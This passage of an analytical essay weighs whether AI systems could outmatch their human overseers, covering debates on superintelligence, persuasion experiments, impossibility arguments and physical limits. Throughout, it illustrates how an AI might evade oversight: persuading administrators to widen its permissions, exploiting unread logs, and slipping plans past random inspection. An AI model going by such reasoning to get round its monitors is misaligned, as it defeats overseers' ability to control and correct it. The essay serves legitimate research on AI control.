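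The premises are reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Even if intelligence is always relative to a goal and an environment, one system might do well in a great many of them, as people do. Things that differ along many dimensions can also still be compared. Carlsmith observes that this is true of houses, since a mansion can be better to live in than a shack. Pinker's definition is helpful for thinking about oversight. If the environment is a company that supervises an AI system, and the goal is something the company wants to prevent, we can ask by Pinker's own standard whether the AI or the company is more intelligent in that environment.

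Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence, so he gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said in a given situation but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If the mind is a kind of computation, such a machine is possible in principle, because it could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Aaronson then added sped-up versions of other great minds, with thousands of copies of each talking to one another. He thought anyone would call the result superintelligent, and that whether people could build it was "merely" a question of engineering.

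Pinker had two good answers and a weaker one, which was that Einstein's brilliance didn't extend beyond physics. Einstein recommended world government as the only way to prevent humanity's destruction, and a machine that gave such advice in seconds would be no wiser. That is true of Einstein, but it doesn't address the version of the idea with many different experts.

Pinker's better argument was that searching for scientific theories a thousand times faster barely helps unless the searcher knows where to look, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. Aaronson replied that he had already assumed a machine as good as Einstein at knowing where to look, and had only then sped it up. I think Aaronson's reply is stronger, since his example included that talent from the start. Pinker also argued that experiments set the pace of science. Faster scientists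 would still have to wait for particle accelerators and clinical trials, so a thousandfold increase in their speed would produce a smaller increase in the speed of science.

That limit matters less in a contest with overseers. If a committee meets once a week, a system that thinks a thousand times faster than its members has the equivalent of nineteen years to prepare for each meeting. It gains no new facts in that time, and the committee can still say no. But it can consider far more of the committee's possible replies than the committee itself can.

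The two men returned to the subject that July. The writer Sarah Constantin had pointed out that Pinker himself defends the general factor in IQ tests, the statistical tendency of people who do well on one test to do well on the others. If that factor measures something real, a machine could presumably have much more of it. Pinker replied that the factor describes differences among humans and explains nothing about how minds work. He compared it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines may tend to have better sound systems, but nobody can design a "supervehicle" by extrapolating the rating.

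Pinker then compared superintelligence to "superpower". People can define the word as flight, X-ray vision, great strength and so on, and they would recognise Superman if they met him. But there is no single physiology called "superpower", and larger doses of steroids will not produce it. Machines can fly and see X-rays, but each ability takes a different technology. Pinker allowed that people could recognise a superintelligence if they saw one, but said that this did not make the idea coherent "in the sense of being physically realizable".

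In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson pointed out that this claim differs from the one Pinker had seemed to make in June. Aaronson calls an idea coherent if people could recognise an instance of it. A perpetual motion machine is coherent in this sense, although physics rules it out. If superintelligence is coherent too, the dispute is about what physics and engineering allow. Aaronson noted that the width of the birth canal and the brain's energy supply had limited human intelligence, and that evolution had not selected for skill at number theory. He saw no reason to think that people were anywhere near the limit of possible intelligence.

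Pinker objected to the test itself, since one could equally claim to recognise a square circle. He restated his view that superintelligence "corresponds to no single actual phenomenon in the world". Aaronson answered that the same was once true of computers. A nineteenth-century sceptic could have asked why anyone would expect one device to play music, carry messages, keep a calendar and do difficult sums. Aaronson saw "no reason of physics or logic" why superintelligence could never exist, but didn't know whether it would.

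Aaronson was right that strategic superiority is a coherent idea. Pinker's analogy counts against the view that intelligence is a single substance that engineers can keep adding, but strategic superiority doesn't depend on that view. A system that used one mechanism to forecast, another to persuade and a third to plan could still outmanoeuvre its overseers. Pinker's remaining argument was about cost and incentive. He pointed out that people had predicted nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that never arrived, and asked why anyone would build a machine with all of a human's abilities when a good tool for each job would do. That was a fair question in 2022, but developers have since answered it by selling general-purpose systems that write emails, computer programs and legal drafts.

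### General at which tasks?

In January 2026, Majumdar made a more technical version of Pinker's complaint in *The Relativity of AGI*. The paper argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine with human-like breadth, is undefined until somebody specifies a family of tasks, a distribution that weights each task, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources.

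His condition for breadth illustrates why. Draw a task τ at random from the distribution μ, and let Π(τ, A; B) be the performance of agent A on it with budget B. The agent has breadth if

P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where θ is the pass mark and δ is the share of failures that the definition tolerates. An agent that passes 97 percent of tasks drawn from office work may pass 40 percent of those drawn from plumbing, so without μ there is no fact about whether it has breadth.

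Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy an agent's generality, but his proof shows less. It moves a share η of the total weight onto one task that the agent fails. The agent then fails at least a share η of the time, which violates the condition if η is larger than δ. So if the definition tolerates 5 percent failures, the theorem needs a shift of more than 5 percent. A smaller shift is enough only for an agent that was already close to the limit. An agent that fails 4 percent of the original tasks would no longer count as general after a shift of slightly more than 1 percent, while one that fails none of them would still count after any shift up to 5 percent.

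Another of his results is simple but more useful here. Across all possible weightings of a finite set of tasks, an agent's lowest average score equals its score on its worst task, because some weighting puts everything on that task. This hardly matters in an ordinary exam, since examiners don't write one consisting only of a candidate's worst question, but in a conflict the opponent may get to choose the task. A system that is brilliant on average can lose to overseers who find its weakness and keep the contest there, and overseers with excellent procedures can lose to a system that finds the one administrator who doesn't follow them. A claim of strategic superiority therefore has to specify which contests are possible and who chooses among them.

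None of this makes superhuman machines impossible. Majumdar writes that strong claims of AGI are undefined without these specifications, which is different from being false. Claims about human ability need such specifications too, since people are good at the tasks their lives have prepared them for and terrible at multiplying twenty-digit numbers.

### Two predicted ceilings

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines can far outperform people at some tasks, such as chess, but they expect few real-world cognitive tasks to be like that. They argue that in many others, people already perform close to the best anyone could, because the rest is chance. As two examples, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.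 Both skills are central to strategic superiority, so if the predictions hold, overseers have much less to fear.

The argument from chance is easiest to see in forecasting. A common measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not), so lower is better. Suppose each event in a set has a 70 percent chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70 percent every time will average 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A mediocre forecaster who says 60 percent every time will average 0.22, which is very close to 0.21, the best average anyone can expect.

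But the floor depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose someone with better information can tell that half of these events have a 95 percent chance and the other half 45 percent. The average is still 70 percent, but this forecaster's expected score falls to about 0.15, because some of what looked like chance was ignorance. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore making an empirical bet that little useful information about world politics remains for a machine to find. They may be right, but the nature of elections doesn't guarantee it.

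Early evidence on the bet is thin. A press article, *AI Is Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), reported on a forecasting competition that began that June. The participants had expected the leading AI system to reach 40 percent of the level of top human forecasters, but a system from the British start-up Mantic scored above 80 percent. That is still short of the best humans, so it does not contradict the prediction. It is also one result from one competition, and it is more than a year old in a field that changes quickly.

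Geopolitical questions are an imperfect test of the forecasting that matters for oversight. A system trying to get around its overseers would need to predict which logs they read and how quickly they respond to an alarm. These habits are far more regular than elections, and a system that worked with the same people every day would have plenty of data about them.

Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI". This comparison works well when the AI's aims do not conflict with those of the people it helps. If the AI advising them has conflicting aims, its advice may not help them. Overseers would then need assistance from another system that they had better reason to trust, and the comparison would depend on how good that system was.

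The research organisation METR measures a system's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. This is a good measure of whether a system can stay on track through a long plan. But succeeding half the time is a low standard for a scheme that fails if anyone notices it, and software tasks involve no opponent trying to stop the system. A long time horizon is evidence of one ingredient of strategic superiority, but it is little guide to how a system would do against people working against it.

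### Testing persuasion

There is much better evidence on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

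| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 human debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them had eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their results improved by one point, which could easily be due to chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked with humans,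 depending on the group.

The AIs were general-purpose models from several companies, instructed to persuade by giving information. Persuasion didn't require a specialized system, which is some evidence against Pinker's forecast of separate gadgets.

The AI normally answered in under a second with 294 words, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way), even though its conversations ran longer, at 6.4 exchanges against 4.7.

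Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI wins by making more checkable claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the slowed one about 12, and across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims closely tracked the size of the effect. This probably explains much of the AI's advantage, but not all of it. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54 percent, which implies that they ended up making between four and five. They tied with an AI that made more than twice as many, so either each of their claims was more persuasive or something else helped them. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants' suspicions that their partner had made things up were almost unrelated to how much the partner had got wrong.

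In a fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

This doesn't test what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, because their prediction was about persuading people to act *against their own self-interest*. They had already discussed an earlier experiment in which an AI tried to get people to give up a £20 bonus to charity. They objected that people often give to charity voluntarily, so such a test is weak evidence of whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. The same objection applies to £1, and even more to changing one's mind about a policy, which requires no sacrifice. The debaters and canvassers also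 worked without the automated tools that Narayanan and Kapoor would allow them.

However, the results weaken the reasons behind the prediction. If skilled people were already near the limit of persuasion, no AI should have beaten world-class debaters by four or five points. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that human slowness is irrelevant to most tasks, but in these conversations speed and length made the difference between a clear win and a tie. A defender of the prediction has to explain why persuading people against their interests should have a limit that ordinary persuasion lacks. There may well be an explanation, since people examine an argument more closely when they could lose something by accepting it, but it would differ from the argument about chance.

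Overseers should also be harder to persuade than the participants, who had volunteered to chat with strangers and had no reason to be on guard. An overseer knows that the other party is an AI, can ask a colleague, and can take time to think. Persuasion can also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Fading matters less if the system needs only one decision that takes effect at once, such as a change to its permissions.

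The slowed-down AI used the same model and instructions, but a rule limiting the speed and length of its messages was enough to remove its advantage over the best humans in the study. Overseers can impose similar rules on the systems they supervise, such as requiring short messages or a day's delay before anyone acts on a request. The rules will hold for as long as the system cannot persuade someone to lift them.

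## Whether mathematics or physics rules out a superhuman general intelligence

Overseers could stop worrying about persuasive machines if mathematics showed that no machine will ever be generally as intelligent as a person. Several writers claim that it does. They are up against a short argument on the other side:

1. Brains are physical systems, and they produce general intelligence.
2. So some physical systems produce general intelligence.
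3. Nothing anyone knows shows that brains are the best such systems there could be.
4. So nothing anyone knows rules out a physical system with more general intelligence than people have.

The conclusion is only that nobody has found a mathematical or physical barrier to a superhuman general intelligence. This does not show that a computer could be such a system or that anyone could build one.

Step 3 rests partly on biology and partly on what engineers can do with digital machines. As Aaronson noted, such things as the width of the birth canal limited the human brain. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, lists several advantages of digital machines that grow with computing power. Engineers can speed a program up, pause it, move it to a better computer, or copy it along with everything it has learned, and the copies can pool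 their experience directly. A million fast copies of an AGI, by which the report means a machine with the abilities of a median person, might outperform any human organisation even if no single copy was brilliant. They also might not, since a million people who can't do calculus would not match Newton by working together. The report leaves open which problems more copies would solve.

### Chalmers's argument and its growth assumptions

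The argument that Chalmers sketched in Brooklyn has a fuller version, published in 2010. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one above that level, and "AI++" for one far above it. His premises are:

1. Unless a defeater intervenes, AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again unless a defeater intervenes.
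3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, with the same exception.
4. So, if no defeater intervenes, machines will reach AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades or years. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to design other intelligent systems. Prinz (2013) gives natural disasters and a lack of motivation as examples, and Chalmers also counted deliberate prevention. A nuclear war would therefore not refute the argument, nor would people following Dennett's advice not to build conscious machines. A ceiling on intelligence just above the human level would refute it, because systems at that ceiling could not design more intelligent ones.

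Most of the problems with the argument are in premise 3. Chalmers supported it with the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10 percent more capable than itself, then after 73 generations the latest machine is about a thousand times as capable as the first (1.1^73 ≈ 1,050). But if each gain is nine-tenths of the one before (10 percent, 9 percent, 8.1 percent and so on), the machines keep improving but never exceed about 2.7 times the starting level.

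Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that Chalmers has given almost no reason to expect the first pattern. Chalmers's evidence was that Turing designed the computer while an average person designed nothing of importance, even though he took their design abilities to differ only slightly. Thorstad objects that this is a single data point from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained. The comparison also confuses intelligence with design skill, since many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

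Thorstad also gives reasons to expect growth to slow. Research gets harder as the easier discoveries are used up. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Bottlenecks also limit growth. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Physical resources also run short. Finally, fast growth in the past is a poor guide to future growth. A 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if growth continued on its past pattern.

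This is a strong case against an intelligence explosion, and Chalmers's single comparison is too little evidence for the conclusion he drew from it. But Thorstad argues only that anyone who predicts such growth needs to give much better evidence, and he says explicitly that he isn't claiming it is physically impossible. His objections also matter much less to whether a machine could outmatch its overseers, which takes far less than a thousandfold gain. He grants that diminishing returns may not much hinder research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". A machine that stalled at 2.7 times its designers' ability, if such a number means anything, would still be well ahead of them.

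One of Thorstad's measurements is evidence against his own argument. He reports that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in Elo ratings at chess and Go. But each equal gain in Elo rating multiplies the ratio of the players' scores by the same factor, so steady linear gains against an opponent whose rating stays the same make that ratio grow exponentially. Overseers are partly like that opponent, because although their tools improve, the people themselves don't get much cleverer from one decade to the next.

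There is also a dispute about whether AI could keep improving quickly as new ideas become harder to find. The semiconductor industry now needs about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep up the same pace of improvement. Genewein and colleagues point out that if researchers were programs, multiplying them by eighteen would require only more computing. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines hardware, investment and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, so the increase would take a little over a year. Thorstad replies that ideas become scarcer no matter who does the research. That is right, but progress also depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. Nobody has measured either rate well enough to say whether the number of researchers would grow fast enough to make up for the scarcity of ideas.

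### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith reject Chalmers's very first premise. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, argue as follows:

1. An AGI would need an intelligence at least comparable to a human being's.
2. The only way to engineer one is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
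3. Such an emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
4. No such model of a complex system is possible.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

They mean "impossible" in a very strong sense, comparing AGI to a perpetual motion machine and writing that no one will ever engineer a machine with even a crow's general cognitive ability. Yet they appeal to nothing beyond physics. They hold that the brain obeys physical laws like everything else, but that we lack the mathematics to apply those laws to it.

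"Complex" is a technical term here for a system that takes in energy from outside, never settles into equilibrium, and changes its own range of possible states. Landgrebe and Smith's favourite example is conversation, in which each remark can change what the speakers are trying to do. A mechanical watch, which equations describe well, is complicated but not complex in this sense.

The formal core of the argument is a property called *ergodicity*, which Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, explain in an essay dated October 2026. A process X is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking across all possible cases at once:

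lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X].

They borrow the physicist Ole Peters's example of a process that fails this condition. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5 percent a round, because ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But one gain and one loss together multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 percent a round. After 100 rounds, players who started with £100 have about £13,150 on average, while the typical player has about 52 pence.

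Landgrebe and Smith then turn to how machines learn. Developers adjust a model f until its average error on n training examples is small:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures how far the model's answer f(xᵢ) is from the correct answer yᵢ. A small average error on the examples is a reliable guide to future error only if future cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic and keep producing situations that no training set has sampled. However well a model does in training, nothing guarantees that it will do well afterwards.

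A non-ergodic process can be very easy to learn. If you draw one coin from a bag holding a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin, and toss it forever, the share of heads will be either 1 or 0, while the average across both coins is ½, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet after one toss anybody can predict all the others. Landgrebe and Smith reasonably warn that simple examples don't generalise to real complex systems. But the example shows that non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a process unlearnable, so they need the further claim that human behaviour lacks recurrent patterns a learner could use. Conversation is full of such patterns, including the rules of syntax, which they concede that language models mostly get right.

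The lack of a guarantee also does not mean that a system will fail. No theorem guarantees that a doctor trained in Leeds will do well in Lagos, but many would. Landgrebe and Smith themselves write that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, which they call intelligence, so at least one physical system has this ability.

#### The reply to the argument from physics

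If the brain is physical, why couldn't a computer simulate it? This objection relies on the *Church-Turing-Deutsch principle*, named partly after the physicist David Deutsch, which holds that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. (The machine Deutsch had in mind was a quantum computer.)

Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is an unproven conjecture. They add that it guarantees a simulation only if the right equations and the starting state are already known. For a brain, the starting state is the quantum state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, together with surroundings that constantly exchange energy and information with them, and nobody could measure that. Finally, they argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one possible course of events, so it would not be a predictive model of an open world.

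The point about measurement refutes the idea that physics by itself makes AGI achievable. The last reply is much weaker. A person is also just one course of events rather than a predictive model of the world, and nobody concludes from this that people aren't intelligent. If engineers had a working simulation of a brain and gave it new things to see and hear, they would have the AGI they wanted.

Landgrebe and Smith also concede in their replies that they do not claim the dynamics of a complex system are uncomputable once known. They claim that nobody can obtain the models, and they accept that this is compatible with simulation being possible in principle. A perpetual motion machine is different, because physics would forbid it even if we had a complete description of one.

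#### Rapaport's objection

The computer scientist William Rapaport had identified the gap three years earlier. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), he splits premise 4 into two claims. The "Epistemic Cannot" is that no currently known mathematical methods can model complex systems, and the "Logical Cannot" is that there cannot be any others. The argument needs the second claim, but Rapaport finds evidence only for the first. The book repeatedly refers to "known" types of model and "existing" forms of mathematics. To support the claim that nothing better will come along, Landgrebe and Smith cite the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, but they give no proof. Turing, by contrast, proved that no program can solve the halting problem. He assumed that some program could tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops, and derived a contradiction.

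Rapaport also doubts that AGI needs such a complete model. Every model leaves something out, including each person's picture of the world, yet people manage. A balloonist who knew the position of every atom in the balloon would not fly it any better. Landgrebe and Smith demand mathematical proof that self-driving cars are reliable, and Rapaport asks why it wouldn't be enough for the cars to have fewer serious accidents than people do. He compares the book to an argument that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. His objection also counts against premise 2, because software might perform the same tasks as a brain by different means.

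Rapaport thinks chatbots only appear to understand, so he wasn't defending current products. But his argument is stronger. The other side is still right that nobody is likely to build a complete, predictive model of a particular human brain. In the terms used here, that is a claim about feasibility, and most AI developers never tried to build such a model.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument offers even less reassurance that an AI could not outmatch its overseers. Their examples of machine failure include missing a pun and answering a cry for help with a routine question, and Rapaport remarks in passing that a machine with those faults "might still 'rule the world'". Landgrebe and Smith do argue that a runaway machine would need to enlist people by persuading them, and that only an AGI could do this for highly complex goals. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments show that machines can out-persuade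 skilled people without anyone having modelled a brain, but they don't refute that claim, because a fourteen-minute chat about policy is not a complex campaign.

#### What the benchmarks leave open

Supporters of AGI often answer such arguments by citing test scores. Landgrebe and Smith devote much of their 2026 essay to arguing that these scores are poor evidence, because test questions leak into training data, some tests reject correct answers, and companies select the results they publish. They cite OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to stop reporting a well-known programming benchmark for such reasons. They also appeal to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

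Much of this is right, but they accept that bad benchmarks can't establish an impossibility, and that models still make measurable, if more modest, progress on tests that resist contamination. They still predict that machines will fail constantly renewed tests, because machines can't cope with sequences of symbols that are absent from their training material.

That prediction already looks doubtful in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention several hundred AI-written manuscripts from OpenAI, many formalized in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Leaked answers wouldn't explain new proofs. But mathematics is unusually tidy, and Landgrebe and Smith could reasonably say that their thesis was always about messier subjects.

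### Gödel's theorem

An older argument does rest on a proof. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, credits it to the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who published it in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, who developed it in books of 1989 and 1994. It starts from a theorem by Kurt Gödel, which applies to any formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a machine could list. Gödel showed how to construct, in any such system, a sentence G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

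Lucas argued that a mathematician can see that a formal system's Gödel sentence is true, while a machine that works by the system's rules can never prove it. He concluded that, since this holds for every machine, none is equivalent to a human mind. If the argument worked, it would be mathematically impossible for any computer, however fast, to match a human mind.

The standard reply to Lucas is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that conditional statement too. To assert G outright, the mathematician must also know that the system is consistent. She may know this about a small, simple system, but Lucas's argument concerns one complicated enough to reproduce all her own reasoning. She has no way of checking that such a system never contradicts itself, and people contradict themselves fairly often.

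Penrose also proposes that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no computer can simulate. That could turn out to be true, but Gödel's theorem doesn't show that such physics exists. The argument from the theorem concerns a peculiar kind of sentence, and an AI system that could never prove its own G could still notice gaps in its oversight, such as logs that nobody reads at weekends.

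### A proof that learning is intractable

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues published a different kind of proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accepted that human thought may be a form of computation, but not that engineers can therefore produce something like it by training on data. They argued that this task is intractable, meaning that the computation required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount would be enough.

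Proofs of this kind concern the worst case, which a small puzzle can illustrate. The numbers 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1 can be divided into two piles with equal totals, for example with 3 and 2 in one pile and 1, 1, 2 and 1 in the other. Six numbers can be split in only 32 ways, so checking them all is easy. Sixty numbers can be split in 2^59 ways, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 18 years to try them all. Nobody knows a method that is fast for every possible list, and most experts believe that none exists.

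But suppose the sixty numbers all lie between 1 and 10, so their total is at most 600. A program can go through the list once, recording which totals it can reach with the numbers so far. It will finish in at most 60 × 600 = 36,000 steps, which takes a fraction of a second. The general hardness result holds because of other lists, whose numbers are so large that this record would be impossibly long.

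Van Rooij and colleagues imagined an engineer who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations paired with human behaviour. She wants a program of limited size that behaves as a person might, and it need only do so slightly more often than chance. They showed that a practical method for finding such programs would also solve a problem that complexity theorists consider intractable. Real engineers have less data and higher standards, which makes the result look even more damning.

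The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof allows the pairs of situation and behaviour to follow practically any pattern, including patterns built to be hard to learn. Human behaviour follows one particular pattern, or a family of related ones. To apply the theorem to people, somebody would have to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases, which would require a precise definition of "human-like". They would also have to consider which patterns a given learning system picks up most easily, since a method can do well on some cases of a hard problem, as the running-totals method does on lists of small numbers.

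Guerzhoy's objection succeeds. As it stands, the proof shows that no practical method can learn *every* pattern of behaviour that a short program could produce, but such a general method isn't needed. The proof doesn't settle whether human behaviour is easy or hard to learn. Even a repaired version would show only that building the machine by learning from examples of behaviour is infeasible, not that the machine is physically impossible.

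### AIXI, the ideal that no computer can run

Mathematics also supplies a description of the best possible general agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter called AIXI. Hutter is one of the authors of *From AGI to ASI*, as is Shane Legg, who worked with him on a matching measure of intelligence. In the usual notation, the score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could generate, where an environment includes a task and its rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Simpler environments count for more, so one whose shortest program is 10 bits long has 1,024 times the weight of one whose shortest program is 20 bits long.

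AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and gives simpler ones higher probability. As observations arrive, it updates the probabilities by Bayes's rule. At every step it chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward across all the hypotheses, so it explores only when exploring is likely to increase that reward. A specialist may still beat AIXI in some environments, because the score is a weighted average over all of them.

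Legg and Hutter specify both the tasks and their weights, which answers part of Majumdar's complaint that "general intelligence" is undefined until somebody does so. It remains open whether an average over all computable worlds matters. AIXI's guarantee does not require an ergodic environment, or one whose rules stay fixed, so an ideal agent does have, at least on average, the guarantee that Landgrebe and Smith found missing from ordinary machine learning.

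No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, including some that never finish. Programs can approximate it and improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for only linear gains. AIXI shows that "more generally intelligent than a person" has a coherent meaning and that the scale has a top, but not how far above people a real machine could get. Standard AIXI is also a poor model of a contest with overseers, because it cannot represent itself as part of its environment and so cannot properly consider that somebody might alter it or switch it off.

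### Limits that apply to any machine

Genewein and colleagues use "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) to mean a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem with the technology of 2010. This is much more demanding than having an advantage over one's overseers. The researchers stress that even such a system would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and they list the limits that would bind it. Overseers need to know whether any of those limits is low enough to protect them.

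| Limit | What it rules out | Does it keep machines below their overseers? |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Signals faster than light, and computing without energy | No, because brains are much further from these limits than machines need to be |
| Real time | Hurrying an experiment that nobody can simulate | Partly, though overseers have to wait too |
| Physical manipulation | Building things instantly or without materials | Yes, as long as people control the equipment |
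| Ignorance | Predicting what one has no information about | Yes, for whatever overseers can keep hidden |
| Complexity | Perfect solutions to some very large problems | Sometimes, as with well-made ciphers |
| Logic | A program that can tell of every program whether it stops | No, because it binds overseers equally |

Physical limits leave a lot of room above the brain's speed and efficiency. Nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second at most, and light is roughly 2.5 million times faster. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. The brain runs on some 20 watts, which at that minimum would be enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Published estimates of the brain's computing rate mostly fall between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second. Even if the top of that range is right and each operation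 erases a hundred bits, a machine could in principle perform several hundred times as many operations on the same power. Today's chips are far less efficient than that, but a data centre can use far more than 20 watts.

Complexity theory mostly rules out perfect solutions, but an AI could outmatch people without them. Genewein and colleagues give the example of chess, which no machine will ever play provably perfectly because there are too many possible games to search. Programs that rely on approximations still play extremely well. They add that for many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation can get may be to find it and run it. This makes it hard to derive a useful upper limit on performance from theory.

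Ciphers are an exception, because their designers look for problems that are hard in nearly every case, not only in the worst one. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a machine that tried 10^18 of them a second would need around ten trillion years to try them all. Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists. But if none does, even a far more intelligent machine would have to get the key from somebody who has it.

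A system's ignorance may be the most useful limit for overseers, because they can create it on purpose. Suppose they inspect one in ten of its actions, chosen by dice rolls that the system cannot predict, however intelligent it is. If its plan needs twenty forbidden steps, the chance that none of them gets inspected is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. Random inspection is much less effective against a plan that needs only one forbidden step, and it gives no protection if the inspectors can't recognise forbidden steps.

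*From AGI to ASI* also discusses a possible ceiling that is lower than any of these. Co-author Alexander Lerchner suspects that systems trained on human concepts can recombine them but can't discover new ones. The report imagines a modern model whose training set is as large as today's but contains only the science of the time before Newton, and says it seems highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. If this "abstraction barrier" is real, it might hold a single system near the human level in science, although large groups of systems might still get past it. The barrier would offer overseers little protection. A system seeking wider permissions could rely on concepts that people have already written a great deal about, such as passwords, deadlines and the administrator who approves requests.

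## Whether strategic superiority requires comprehension

A system that gets an administrator to grant it wider permissions must have something right about administrators. It might accurately understand who approves what and why, or it might only have found a wording that happens to work. If such tricks are enough at every level of skill, overseers could lose to a machine that understands nothing. But if tricks stop being enough at some point, a machine that reliably outmatches its overseers will also understand a good deal.

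Over the past half-century, several researchers have tried to prove that skill requires a model of whatever one is dealing with. The proofs have improved a lot, but they still prove less than their titles suggest.

### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is anything that responds to disturbances to control the outcome, such as a control tower that keeps aircraft apart when it snows. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed to have shown that designing a good regulator always involves making a model of the system it regulates. They drew the same conclusion about the brain, which regulates its owner's chances of survival.

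They counted a regulator as successful if it makes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how unpredictable they are, as low as possible. The proof is short:

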